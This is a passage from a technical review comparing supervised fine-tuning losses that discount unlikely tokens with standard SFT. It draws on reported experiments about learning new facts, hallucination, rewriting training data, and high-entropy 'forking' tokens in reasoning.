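| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 13.3 / 21.8 | 29.2 / 29.6 | 30.3 / 23.3 |

Plain *p* does better by 8.5 to 14.6 points on short solutions, slightly better on medium ones, and worse by 5.1 to 29.4 points on long ones. The subject and the models stay the same, so a rule that classes mathematics as "model-strong" cannot predict this reversal. The continuum could still hold if the long solutions had a much lower mean token probability, but Yu, Liang and colleagues do not report that figure. Their explanation is that unlikely tokens in short solutions are mostly noise, while those in long solutions serve to change course or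 try another approach.

The models' answers suggest that training on long solutions with plain *p* can fail in more than one way. Qwen2.5-7B wrote answers averaging about 29,000 tokens, twice as long as after SFT, which suggests that it hadn't learned when to stop. But Qwen3-4B-Base wrote answers about half as long as after SFT. It scored slightly higher than the SFT model on MATH (74.2 against 71.9) but much lower on the harder AIME 2024 problems (12.5 against 24.4). It seems not to have learned to work at length, which matters most on hard problems.

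Length may not be the only cause, because the short solutions also had different authors. Yu, Liang and colleagues used the same training settings for both losses without tuning them separately, and trained for one pass on the short solutions but three on the others. Wu and colleagues still found DFT nine points ahead of SFT on solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. But the best score for every model in the table came from SFT on long solutions. Plain *p*'s largest gains came on the short solutions, where SFT did worst.

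## Does discounting stop a model from learning new facts?

*On the Generalization of SFT*, which introduced DFT, also reports a case where it fails. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on Natural Questions, a set of real users' factual queries with answers in Wikipedia. SFT raised accuracy from 31.24 to 36.62 percent, while DFT lowered it to 30.14 percent. They attribute this to DFT weighting tokens by the model's confidence, which reinforces the model's existing predictions and hinders learning when it lacks the relevant knowledge. They recommend SFT for teaching facts. *Aligning LLMs with Biomedical Knowledge using Balanced Fine-Tuning* argues that DFT has the same problem in medicine, where it suppresses dense technical content along with quirks of style.

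Wu and colleagues report only one comparison on Natural Questions, and they don't name the model or say how many runs they did. DFT's drop of 1.1 points could easily be chance, though the 6.5-point gap between DFT and SFT is harder to attribute to chance. It is also unclear how far the test measures new knowledge, because the model could already answer nearly a third of the questions and most pretraining data includes Wikipedia. Learning the answer to one question rarely gives a model the answer to another, so if the test questions differed from the training questions, as is usual, SFT's gain must have come largely from better recall or better-formatted answers.

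### How long an unlikely token takes to learn

A model with only two tokens shows how discounting could block a new fact. Fix the rival token's logit at 0 and call the demonstrated token's logit *z*, so that *p* = e^z / (1 + e^z). Suppose that training runs smoothly instead of in steps, with *z* rising at a rate equal to the push on it. This idealisation is called gradient flow. The push is 1 − *p* under SFT and *p*(1 − *p*) under DFT. Since *p* changes by *p*(1 − *p*) for each unit of *z*,

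SFT: dp/dt = *p*(1 − *p*)²

DFT: dp/dt = *p*²(1 − *p*)²

The time needed to reach a probability of 0.5 is the integral of 1 divided by the rate. The two integrals are

SFT: log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) + 1/(1 − *p*)

DFT: 2 log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) + 1/(1 − *p*) − 1/*p*

each taken at 0.5 minus its value at the start. For a token that starts at 0.0001, the SFT expression is 2 at the end and −9.21 + 1.00 at the start, a difference of 10.2. The DFT expression is 0 at the end and −18.4 + 1.0 − 10,000 at the start, a difference of about 10,017.

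| Starting probability | Time to reach 0.5 with SFT | Time to reach 0.5 with DFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.1 | 13 |
| 0.01 | 5.6 | 108 |
| 0.001 | 7.9 | 1,013 |
| 0.0001 | 10.2 | 10,017 |

If the token starts out ten times less likely, SFT takes a little over 2 units longer, while DFT takes eight to ten times as long. DFT spends about 90 percent of the 10,017 units raising the token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.001. Milder discounts slow learning far less. Starting from 0.0001, the token needs about 200 units with the weight *p*^0.5 and at most 102 with any weight that never falls below 0.1.

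A real model could learn the fact faster or slower than these times suggest, because its tokens share parameters. Other demonstrations about the same kiln might make "exhaust" more likely before that token has received much weight of its own. If they raised its probability from 0.0001 to 0.01, DFT would need only 108 more units. But if most of the kiln's other fault codes concern the thermocouple, training on them may make "exhaust" less likely after "E7".

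The toy model also leaves out the optimiser. AdamW removes most of the overall difference in update size, but it does not restore the balance between tokens. In a response with 99 tokens at a probability of 0.9 and one at 0.0001, the unlikely token supplies 9 percent of the total push under SFT and about 0.001 percent under DFT.

### Tests on facts the model did not know

Heimann and Jacob (2026) test this more directly in *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*. They collected 1,176 yes-or-no facts about housing law in particular jurisdictions, for which Qwen3.5-9B-Base had no confident answer. Each demonstration contains the answer, a legal citation and some standard prose.

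The answer score measures how well a model separates the jurisdictions where the answer is yes from those where it is no, where 0.5 is chance level. The citation score is how often the model ranks the right citation above nine others. Anchored SFT is DFT with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The scores after training are averages of three runs.

| Training | Qwen3.5-9B: answers / citations | Llama-3.1-8B: answers / citations |
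|---|---|---|
| None | 0.560 / 0.580 | 0.507 / 0.800 |
| SFT | 0.652 / 0.988 | 0.630 / 0.991 |
| DFT | 0.529 / 0.483 | 0.515 / 0.541 |
| Anchored SFT | 0.509 / 0.645 | 0.486 / 0.788 |
| SFT without the bulk of the boilerplate | 0.768 / 0.379 | 0.727 / 0.577 |
| SFT with equal weight for each stretch of text | 0.769 / 0.972 | 0.765 / 0.993 |

Neither model learned the answers with DFT, and both were worse at citations than before training. The two-token calculation doesn't fully explain this. A model may give yes and no probabilities near 0.5 each, in which case DFT's gradient is half of SFT's, not a ten-thousandth. A better explanation may be that DFT favors the most common answer. The right answer to a question varies between jurisdictions, and until the model can distinguish them, it minimizes the DFT loss by giving the most common answer for all of them.

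SFT was not the best way to teach these facts either. It weights every token equally, so 81 percent of the weight went to citations and 5 percent to answers. Heimann and Jacob's method divides the tokens into stretches of answer, citation and prose, and gives each stretch the same total weight. This raised the answer scores by more than 0.1 on both models. Leaving out most of the boilerplate taught Qwen the answers about as well but made its citations worse. A developer can therefore teach a fact while ignoring most of the tokens in a demonstration, as long as the ignored tokens don't include the fact itself.

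Heimann and Jacob also built two datasets of false facts that could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. One contained 229 facts made by altering values in real passages of eviction law, and the other contained invented doses for 1,000 drugs. Before training, Qwen gave the altered legal values an average log-probability of −4.99 per token, or a probability of 0.7 percent. DFT lowered it to −12.56, or about 0.0004 percent. For the invented doses, the average was −2.81 before training, −1.09 after SFT and −11.22 after DFT.

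DFT thus made the taught values much less likely, even though its update for a demonstrated token always pushes that token's probability up. The fall must come from updates for other tokens, which change the same parameters. DFT did not preserve the old facts either, since the log-probability of the true legal values fell from −2.65 to −7.84. *PriFT* describes a similar pattern in its own experiments. Under DFT, tokens that were likely under the pretrained model move towards a probability of 1, and unlikely tokens are suppressed more than under SFT. The effect reinforces itself, because a token that becomes more likely also gets more weight in the loss.

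Heimann and Jacob work at the company Ivo AI and were comparing their own method with rival ones. They used LoRA and the same learning rate for every method, although they report that their findings hold at other rates. Most of their scores come from having the model rank candidate answers, which is easier than producing the fact unaided. These caveats cast more doubt on their own method's claimed lead than on DFT's failure, which recurred on both models and all three datasets.

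### Reverse KL on recent news

*Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* compares the two directions of KL divergence on facts new to the model. The method uses two copies of one model. The teacher receives the question and the demonstrated response, while the student receives only the question. At each position in the demonstrated response, the student learns to match the teacher's next-token distribution. The teacher's parameters slowly follow the student's during training.

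The new facts came from 400 questions about news events that happened after the training cutoff of the model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The researchers trained the model on paraphrased questions and answers and tested it on the original wording, so it couldn't succeed by memorising a sentence. They also trained it on requests to use software tools, which it could already handle to some extent. Scores are the percentage correct.

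| Task | Before training | SFT | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News facts | 1.50 | 36.75 | 38.00 | 11.00 |
| Tool use | 34.02 | 60.83 | 66.30 | 55.67 |

Reverse KL lowered scores by 27 points on the news facts and by 10.6 points on tool use. The tool-use gap is also less certain, because that test has only 97 examples.

In the two-token model, reverse KL suffers from the same shrinking factor as DFT. If the teacher gives the correct token a probability P, the push on the student's logit is P − *p* with forward KL. With reverse KL it is

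*p*(1 − *p*) × [log(P/(1 − P)) − log(*p*/(1 − *p*))]

When P is 0.9 and *p* is 0.0001, forward KL gives a push of 0.90 and reverse KL gives 0.0011. DFT, training on the correct token alone, gives 0.0001. The term in square brackets grows only logarithmically as the student's error gets worse, so it can't make up for a very small *p*. The experiment uses only one model and doesn't test DFT, but it supports the idea that multiplying by the student's own probability hinders the learning of new facts.

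The same researchers tested an earlier method in which the student writes its own response and the teacher corrects it. On the news facts, this method reached 10.25, 7.75 and 5.75 percent on three models, compared with 36.75, 35.50 and 48.25 percent for SFT. Trying five or six learning rates improved it only marginally. The student's early responses about an unfamiliar event are usually wrong, so the teacher ends up correcting text that never contains the fact. Like discounting, this method gives the model little practice with anything it would not already write, although it does not discount demonstrated tokens.

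### Keeping the fact but changing the words around it

Discounting might be unnecessary if developers could remove the surprising wording from a demonstration and keep the surprising fact. *MIXSD* (2026) presents MixSD, which attempts this by rewriting the demonstrations before training. Given the text so far, the base model predicts the next token twice, once with the correct answer in its prompt and once without. MixSD takes the token from the informed prediction with probability 1 − λ and from the uninformed one with probability λ. An automatic checker rejects responses that have lost the fact. The model then trains on the new text with the ordinary SFT loss, so the surprising tokens that remain keep their full weight.

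The researchers invented facts about fictional people, places and organisations, and counted the tokens with a surprisal above 8, meaning a probability below 0.034 percent. These tokens made up 27 to 42 percent of the original responses, depending on the model and dataset, but 3 to 8 percent after light mixing (λ = 0.3). With λ at 0.3 or 0.5, each rewritten response still contained, on average, 81 to 98 percent of the distinct surprising tokens in its original.

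The share of surprising tokens falls mostly because MixSD dilutes them in longer responses. For Qwen3-1.7B, the smaller fictional dataset had 818 surprising tokens before mixing and 853 after, but the responses became more than four times as long. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the number rose from 572 to 1,492. The survival figure also tends to overstate survival, since it counts a token wherever it appears, and a longer text has more chances to contain it.

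The researchers also trained on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 difficult factual questions. In the table below, recall is the percentage of training questions that the model answers correctly without help. "Other skills" is the average score on five tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge. MixSD uses λ = 0.3.

| Facts and model | Recall: before / SFT / MixSD | Other skills: before / SFT / MixSD |
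|---|---|---|
| Fictional, Qwen3-1.7B | 0 / 99.0 / 100.0 | 56.5 / 14.3 / 39.9 |
| Fictional, Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0 / 100.0 / 94.0 | 82.6 / 43.2 / 74.3 |
| Fictional, Qwen3-8B | 0 / 100.0 / 99.0 | 72.2 / 46.1 / 70.0 |
| SimpleQA, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.5 / 8.5 / 7.1 | 56.5 / 8.7 / 24.4 |
| SimpleQA, Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 3.4 / 18.8 / 10.5 | 82.6 / 26.6 / 76.2 |
| SimpleQA, Qwen3-8B | 2.5 / 16.8 / 9.0 | 72.2 / 30.4 / 66.9 |

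On the fictional facts, MixSD taught nearly as much as SFT and preserved far more of the models' other skills. On SimpleQA, the two larger models gained a little under half as much recall with MixSD as with SFT. This may be partly because the researchers discarded any SimpleQA example whose rewritten response was still wrong after ten retries. The models also trained on SimpleQA for only one pass, compared with 20 for the fictional facts. Heavier mixing (λ = 0.7) reduced recall of the fictional facts more clearly, to between 71 and 85 percent.

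Much of the damage from SFT seems to come from the form of the responses. After SFT on a larger set of fictional facts, about half of Qwen3-1.7B's errors on a general-knowledge test contained fictional names from the training data, and nearly all the rest were short stock answers without reasoning. *RoCo-ACE* (2026) similarly notes that training on full answers teaches facts strongly but also fits the model to the answers' generic wording and style. Having the informed model rewrite the response, with no uninformed tokens mixed in, was enough for Qwen3-4B-Instruct to reach 99 percent recall and score 76.4 on other skills. With the same treatment, Qwen3-1.7B scored 8.6 on other skills, below its score after SFT, so rewording alone doesn't always help.

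MixSD's success does not fully support either side of the dispute. It supports the view that unlikely wording does harm, but MixSD teaches the facts by keeping the full loss on the unlikely tokens that state them. The experiment did not include DFT, so it can't show how much of the same benefit a discount would have brought.

### Do facts belong in fine-tuning at all?

A defender of discounting can reply that developers should use fine-tuning for skills and behaviour and teach facts another way, such as continued pretraining, in which the model trains on documents instead of demonstrations. But continued pretraining normally uses the same undiscounted loss as standard SFT, so a defender who recommends it concedes that unlikely tokens need their full weight in statements of fact.

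Continued pretraining is not a reliable solution either. *KItCAT* (2026) trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on four collections of documents, including descriptions of 24 fictional companies. The model answered an average of 17.6 percent of the test questions correctly, and 13.6 percent of those about the companies. Supervised methods that train on questions and answers have a related weakness. In *From Memorization to Absorption* (2026), a model trained with the strongest one recalled 54.54 percent of single new facts but correctly answered only 7.10 percent of questions that required an inference from them.

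The other alternative is retrieval, which finds relevant text when a user asks a question and adds it to the prompt. *MIXSD* supports this approach. Before any fine-tuning, the three Qwen3 models could answer none of the questions about the smaller set of fictional facts, but they answered 84 to 100 percent when their prompts contained the relevant facts among about 50 others. Facts in the prompt help less with harder questions. *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (2026) supplies the missing facts directly in the prompt for questions that need several steps of reasoning. This helped some models substantially on questions based on Wikipedia, but the gains on code and mathematics were small, and some models did worse. Adding irrelevant facts also lowered some models' scores.

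Retrieval depends on the model being able to use the text it receives, and fine-tuning can damage that ability. After SFT on the fictional facts, Qwen3-1.7B correctly answered 9 percent of the questions when the facts were in its prompt, down from 100 percent. With MixSD instead of SFT, it answered 75 percent correctly.

Even where retrieval works well, it can replace only some of what a model learns from the unlikely tokens in a demonstration. The kiln's owner could get the meaning of code E7 from a manual, so the developer would lose little by discounting "exhaust". But the model would not learn from the manual to reconsider its 80-minute estimate, or to refuse to explain how to switch off the door lock.

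## Does discounting unfamiliar tokens prevent hallucination?

A defender of discounting can also argue that a model is better off not learning some facts. Language models hallucinate, meaning they state falsehoods fluently, as if they were established. When a demonstration contains a fact the model does not know, it trains the model to give a specific answer that its earlier training does not support, and the model may learn to give unsupported answers elsewhere. The tokens that state such a fact usually have low probabilities, so discounting them should reduce this effect.

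Several experiments support the claim that training on unknown facts causes hallucination. They reduce hallucination by removing examples, rewriting responses or changing how training proceeds. None of them uses DFT or a similar discount, so they provide only indirect evidence about discounting.

### Learning unknown facts makes known ones less reliable

The main experimental evidence for the argument comes from Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They first sorted short factual questions by whether Google's PaLM 2-S could already answer them. To do this, they asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt, and each time recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 sampled ones.

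| Category | The model's answers before fine-tuning | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | The most likely answer is right with every prompt | 24% |
| Maybe known | The most likely answer is right with some prompts | 23% |
| Weakly known | The most likely answer is never right, but some sampled answers are | 17% |
| Unknown | No answer is ever right | 36% |

They then fine-tuned the model on training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The test questions were about other facts, so memorising the training answers couldn't help. A lower test score meant the model had become worse at using what it already knew.

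The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its accuracy on held-out questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. By 50 passes it had memorised all the examples and that accuracy had fallen, most when the data contained many unknown facts. Removing the unknown examples made almost no difference at the peak but prevented most of the later decline.

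Gekhman and colleagues summarise the pattern with a fitted equation:

test accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K and U are the known and unknown examples the model has learned, each as a share of the training set. If half the set is unknown, learning all of that half should lower accuracy by 4.15 points. In the actual run, accuracy fell by 4.2 points, from a peak of 43.0 to 38.8 at the end. The effect also appeared, though smaller, on kinds of question that were missing from the training data.

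The unknown facts thus do little harm unless the model learns them. This is the best evidence for discounting, because a loss that leaves those facts unlearned should act like early stopping applied only to them. Ordinary early stopping is simpler, but Gekhman and colleagues note that it may work less well when the data mixes tasks that need different amounts of training.

However, training only on maybe-known facts gave higher test accuracy (43.6 percent) than training only on highly known facts (40.5 percent) or unknown ones (37.5 percent). Too steep a discount could therefore suppress examples that help a model recall facts it half knows.

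### How models answer unfamiliar questions

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied questions the model had never been able to answer. They argue that a model can still lower its loss on these unfamiliar examples by learning which responses usually accompany them. If it knows none of the answers, the best it can do is a "blind guess", the one distribution of responses that minimises total loss over all unfamiliar examples.

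Researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the correct answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, but the answers to unfamiliar questions were all B or C. The fine-tuned model answered familiar test questions normally, but as the questions became less familiar, its predictions approached an even split between B and C. When the unfamiliar training answers were spread over all four letters, the model's guesses on unfamiliar test questions were too.

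When a model trained with the ordinary SFT loss has to guess blindly, it gives each answer about as often as that answer appears in the unfamiliar examples. A model that had fully minimised the DFT loss would always guess the most common answer. It would usually be right a little more often, but it would give every wrong answer with complete confidence. Neither loss rewards the model for saying that it is guessing.

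### Forgetting through interference

A model can also start making errors on facts it used to get right. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, treat such errors as forgetting. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 highly known facts and 8,000 unknown ones, then tested it on other highly known facts.

| Training | New facts learned | Held-out known facts answered correctly |
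|---|---|---|
| SFT on known facts only | – | 95.8% |
| SFT on known and unknown facts | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| The same, updating only the attention layers | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| The same, with self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

Updating only the attention layers, which move information between tokens, taught the model the question format but almost none of the new facts, and the model kept most of the old ones. Kaplan and colleagues also froze other parts of the network, and found that the more new facts a model learned, the more old ones it lost. Discounting slows the learning of new facts too, which might protect old ones but doesn't guarantee it. In Heimann and Jacob's tests, DFT made true facts less likely as well as new ones.

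Self-distillation may let developers limit forgetting without discounting unlikely tokens. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model on known facts for one pass and froze a copy. They then trained the model on all the facts with the ordinary SFT loss, plus a penalty for moving its next-token distributions away from the copy's. The unlikely tokens kept their full loss, and the model learned nearly all the new facts while forgetting far fewer old ones.

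To find the cause of the forgetting, the researchers invented places and taught the model which country each was in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", made from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". For two intermediate sets, the researchers replaced one or two pieces of a realistic name with pieces of an identifier. The table shows the results for 10,000 new places. Similarity is between the model's internal representations of the new names and those of real cities, measured before fine-tuning.

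| New names | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

With a million new places, realistic names cost 39 points and identifiers at most 4. Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simple model of memory, in which each subject has an internal representation *k* and each answer has a direction *u*. One training step on a new fact changes the score of answer *y* for an old subject by approximately

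η × ⟨u_y, u_new − ū⟩ × ⟨k_new, k_old⟩

Here η is the learning rate, ū is the average answer direction under the model's current prediction, and the angle brackets measure how much two vectors point the same way. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece, because the two names have similar representations.

DFT multiplies the training step by the token's probability, so in this simple model it shrinks both the interference with old facts and the learning of the new fact by that factor. If training continues until the model has learned the new fact, the total interference should be about the same as with SFT.

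Kaplan and colleagues think their results are hard to reconcile with a purely behavioural explanation, in which training on unknown facts teaches a general habit of guessing. They argue that identifiers and realistic names introduce the same number of unknown facts, so both should encourage guessing. This is reasonable, but a model can easily tell an identifier from a city name and could learn to guess only for identifiers. The experiment also tests facts the model used to know well, whereas Kang and colleagues studied facts it never knew. Interference may explain errors on facts the model once knew, while blind guessing may explain errors on facts it never learned.

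Training only on familiar material can also reduce accuracy. When Kaplan and colleagues trained the model on highly known facts alone, its accuracy on weakly known facts fell from about 16 percent to between 4 and 5 percent. When they included unknown facts, it stayed at about 14 percent. Ordinary SFT also did less damage on realistic data. After training on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, accuracy on known facts was 7.4 points below its peak but only 2.6 points below its starting point.

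### A late dose of known facts

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found that the mix and order of the examples also matter. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study. They used continued pretraining to teach Qwen2.5-1.5B the facts about 2,000 of them, then fine-tuned it on questions about half of those 2,000 and tested it on the other half.

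When unknown people replaced the known ones for a single attribute, average accuracy on that attribute fell from 54 to 25 percent. Accuracy fell by about 1.5 points on the other attributes and 3.5 points on real-world questions. Part of the large fall may come from the lack of training on known examples of that attribute, since the swap removed them all. Even a small number of unknown examples did severe damage when no known examples of the same kind remained, but they did much less when some were kept.

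The fine-tuned network also gave less weight to the person's name when it produced the answer. Dang and colleagues tried to restore that weight with a method called KnownPatch, in which a small set of known facts comes at the end of training. The rest of the training data contained only unknown facts. When known facts made up the last 20 percent, accuracy on the invented people approached that of a model trained only on known facts, and accuracy on real-world questions was slightly higher. Putting the known facts last worked better than shuffling the same examples together, even when known facts made up only 5 percent of the data. KnownPatch also helped with attributes that the late examples didn't cover, so it does more than refresh particular facts.

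Like self-distillation, KnownPatch reduces hallucination without discounting any tokens. Both methods weaken the case for discounting as the remedy, but they support the idea that training on unfamiliar tokens leads to hallucination.

### Dropping examples, masking facts and discounting tokens

Researchers often cite this work to support any method that discounts unfamiliar content, but these methods do very different things. The kiln response, which contains a new fault code and a wrong waiting time, shows how they differ.

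| Intervention | What the model still learns from the kiln response |
|---|---|
| Dropping the whole example | Nothing |
| Masking the unknown fact | Everything except "exhaust", including the wrong waiting time |
| Discounting every unlikely token | Mostly wording it already finds likely, and little of the fault code, the error, the reasoning step or the refusal |

Gekhman and colleagues remove whole examples, each a question with a short answer. Removing a long response because it contains one unfamiliar fact would waste much more data. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) instead compare ways of changing the responses so that they contain only what the base model knows. They call this knowledge-aligned SFT.

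The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on 3,468 demonstrations from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. Of the two existing methods, FLAME replaces factual responses with the base model's own, and UNIT-cut deletes claims to which the base model gives a low probability. The researchers added two more. Evidence Rewrite starts with the base model's own responses and keeps only the claims that Wikipedia supports. Recall Rewrite breaks each original response into claims, asks the base model five questions about each one, and removes the claims it can't recall consistently. The researchers then asked the models for biographies of 500 people and checked the claims automatically.

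| Training data | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original responses | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% |
| UNIT-cut | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

Recall Rewrite produced the most reliable biographies, but the model refused half the requests and made half as many supported claims. UNIT-cut is more encouraging for defenders of discounting because it selects content by its probability. The reported shares imply that it reduced unsupported claims by about a third, from roughly 9,000 to 6,100, and lost almost none of the supported ones. But UNIT-cut deletes unlikely claims from the response, whereas DFT leaves them in place.

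*PRISM* (Xu, Zheng and Song, 2026) leaves the text unchanged and uses a risk score for each sentence to penalize tokens that state poorly supported facts. The penalty applies only where the model already ranks the demonstrated token first, so it holds back confident predictions. This is nearly the reverse of what DFT does.

PRISM's average score on three factual tests was higher than SFT's by 0.5 points on Qwen3-4B, 2.8 on Qwen3-8B and 1.4 on Llama-3.1-8B. Two of these tests supplied relevant passages with each question, and the third checked answers against a reference text. The tests therefore measure how faithfully a model uses information supplied to it more than whether it invents facts from memory.

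### Learning the confident sentence without the fact

A discount could teach a model to sound like an expert without teaching it the facts. In "Code E7 means that the exhaust fan has stopped", the words around "exhaust" are ordinary. Suppose a typical one starts with probability 0.5 and "exhaust" with 0.02. SFT pushes the ordinary word about half as hard as "exhaust" (0.5 against 0.98), while DFT pushes it about 13 times as hard (0.25 against 0.0196). With DFT, the model gets practice at explaining fault codes confidently, but may still write "thermocouple" instead of "exhaust" because it favoured that word before training.

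The objection is easy to overstate, because SFT teaches the same confident tone. But SFT also teaches the fact, so the model can at least answer correctly about code E7. Either model may guess when asked about a code that no demonstration covered. The base model is also already likely to produce much of the confident wording, so training with either loss does little to reinforce it.

There is little direct evidence. The closest is an ablation of PRISM on Qwen3-4B. It kept the masking, which Xu and colleagues describe as leaving risky facts out of the SFT loss while training on the text around them, but removed the penalty on confident predictions. This version averaged 73.84 on the factual tests, slightly below plain SFT at 74.01. Masking alone brought no benefit, as the objection predicts, but the gap is tiny, the result covers one model, and the tests barely measure recall.

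UNIT-cut, which removes the sentence along with the fact, did reduce unsupported claims. This also fits the objection, but the two experiments differ in their data, tests and choice of facts, so the comparison is only suggestive. A proper test would train the same model separately with DFT, masked facts and deleted claims, then count each version's false answers about things the model never knew.

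### Rewriting the answer to admit uncertainty

Developers can also keep the unfamiliar question and change the response. Gekhman and colleagues took a training set in which half the facts were unknown to the model and replaced the answers to the questions about those facts with "I don't know". At the early stopping point, the model answered 58.7 percent of the test questions and got 61.8 percent of those right. That is 36 percent of all the questions answered correctly and 22 percent wrongly, compared with 43 and 57 percent for the model trained on the original answers. Longer training did not change its accuracy on the questions it answered.

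Replacing unknown facts with "I don't know" teaches the model how to respond to unfamiliar questions, which removing those facts does not. But the replaced answers have to be ones the model doesn't know. Kang and colleagues used "I don't know" as the answer to the unfamiliar questions in one training set and to the same number of randomly chosen questions in another. The model trained on the first set declined to answer more often as questions became less familiar, while the other declined equally often regardless of familiarity.

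Becker and colleagues found something similar in longer responses. They built training sets that each contained 302 refusals and differed only in the claims made by the other responses. When those responses contained only known factual claims, the model refused 214 of the 500 biography requests. When half the claims were unknown, it refused 13. This is probably because the first set paired unfamiliar material only with refusals, while the second also paired it with confident statements.

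The drawback is that models refuse too many requests. The model trained with Recall Rewrite refused 30 of 541 prompts in a test of instruction-following, most of them requests for creative writing. Long responses also take a lot of work to rewrite, since a developer must remove the unfamiliar details and keep the rest. Kang and colleagues avoided this by using reinforcement learning, with a reward model trained to give low scores to claims it couldn't judge. The share of true facts in biographies rose from 47 percent after SFT to 64 percent after reinforcement learning.

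Combining these rewrites with a discount could backfire. A base model that normally attempts an answer gives "I don't know" a low probability, so DFT would at first teach the phrase far more slowly than SFT. The model might still learn it, because the phrase recurs in many demonstrations. It could then become the most common response to unfamiliar questions, and DFT would favour it. Otherwise, the model would keep guessing despite the demonstrations written to correct this.

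## Are unlikely tokens the turning points of a reasoning chain?

Some unlikely tokens in a worked solution may determine its direction. In the kiln response, "But" begins the step that accounts for the broken fan and doubles the wait. Words such as "however" and "instead", or the name of a method, can do the same in a mathematics solution. If many unlikely tokens are turning points, discounting them could produce a model that writes fluent steps but cannot change course.

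### How to find a decisive token

Resampling measures a token's effect directly. A researcher keeps the solution up to that token, has the model finish it 100 times, and counts the correct final answers. The researcher then adds the token and repeats the process. If V is the share of correct answers,

effect of the token = V(text with the token) − V(text before the token)

Suppose the model gets the kiln's waiting time right in 20 of 100 continuations that start just before "But" and in 70 of 100 that start just after it. The effect is +0.50, with a standard error of about 0.06. The method takes a lot of compute, since testing every position in a 400-token solution requires 40,000 continuations.

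Replacement swaps the token for another that is plausible under the model and compares the accuracy of the continuations. Replacing "roughly" with "about" should not affect the answer, but replacing "But" with "To" might make it wrong. Critical-token fine-tuning applies this by training only on tokens whose replacement turns a correct solution into a wrong one.

Both tests need a checkable answer, and both depend on the model that writes the continuations. If that model can't follow the approach a demonstrator has chosen, the choice will appear to have no effect, even though it is what the model needs to learn.

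Entropy takes much less compute to measure, because one pass over the text gives a value for every position. But it measures only how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are, and they may be spread over synonyms.

### Training on the uncertain fifth

*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured Qwen3-8B's entropy at more than a million token positions in its answers to competition mathematics problems. Entropy was below 0.01 at about half of the positions and above 0.672 at a fifth. The tokens with the highest average entropy included "however", "wait", "suppose" and "since", which often link one step to the next. The tokens with the lowest were mostly word endings and fragments of code or formulas.

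Wang and colleagues call the uncertain fifth of tokens "forking tokens". To test whether these tokens matter, they changed the sampling temperature only at those positions. Lowering it, which makes the model choose the most probable token more often, hurt accuracy much more than lowering it at all the other positions.

They then used reinforcement learning (RL) to train two versions of each of three models on problems with checkable answers. One version trained on all tokens, and the other only on the 20 percent with the highest entropy. The scores are averages over six mathematics tests.

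| Model | Score: all tokens / top 20% | Answer length in tokens: all tokens / top 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B base | 53.71 / 54.23 | 4,022 / 5,508 |
| Qwen3-14B base | 61.40 / 64.39 | 4,752 / 7,628 |
| Qwen3-32B base | 66.59 / 70.69 | 5,849 / 7,227 |

Training the 8B model on only the other 80 percent of tokens made it substantially worse than training on all of them.

Part of this result follows from the size of the gradients. Where the entropy is below 0.01, the most likely token has a probability above 0.998, so the gradient on a sampled token averages less than 0.003. For a 60/40 choice between two tokens, the entropy is 0.67 and the gradient averages 0.48. Half of all tokens could therefore contribute very little to training in either version. That explains why leaving them out does no harm, but not why the larger models improved.

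It is less certain that the forking-token method improves results than that it does no harm. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared it with their own method in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*. The forking-token method scored 55.88 on Qwen3-14B-Base and 51.49 on Qwen2.5-32B. Clip-Higher, a core part of the recipe Wang and colleagues used for both of their versions, scored 56.16 and 51.48 while training on all tokens. However, Huang and colleagues limited answers to 8,192 tokens, while Wang and colleagues allowed 20,480. The lower limit may have removed much of the benefit, since the forking-token models wrote longer answers, which averaged about 12,000 tokens on the hardest tests.

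### High entropy is not low probability

A 60/40 choice between two tokens is just uncertain enough to count as a fork, but neither token is unlikely. The forking-token result therefore supports training at positions where the next token is uncertain, which is different from training on tokens to which the model assigns low probability.

Neither paper reports the overlap between unlikely tokens and forking tokens, but the entropy measurements limit it. Huang and colleagues focus on the least likely 1 percent of sampled tokens. Even if all of these were forking tokens, they would make up only 5 percent of all forking tokens.

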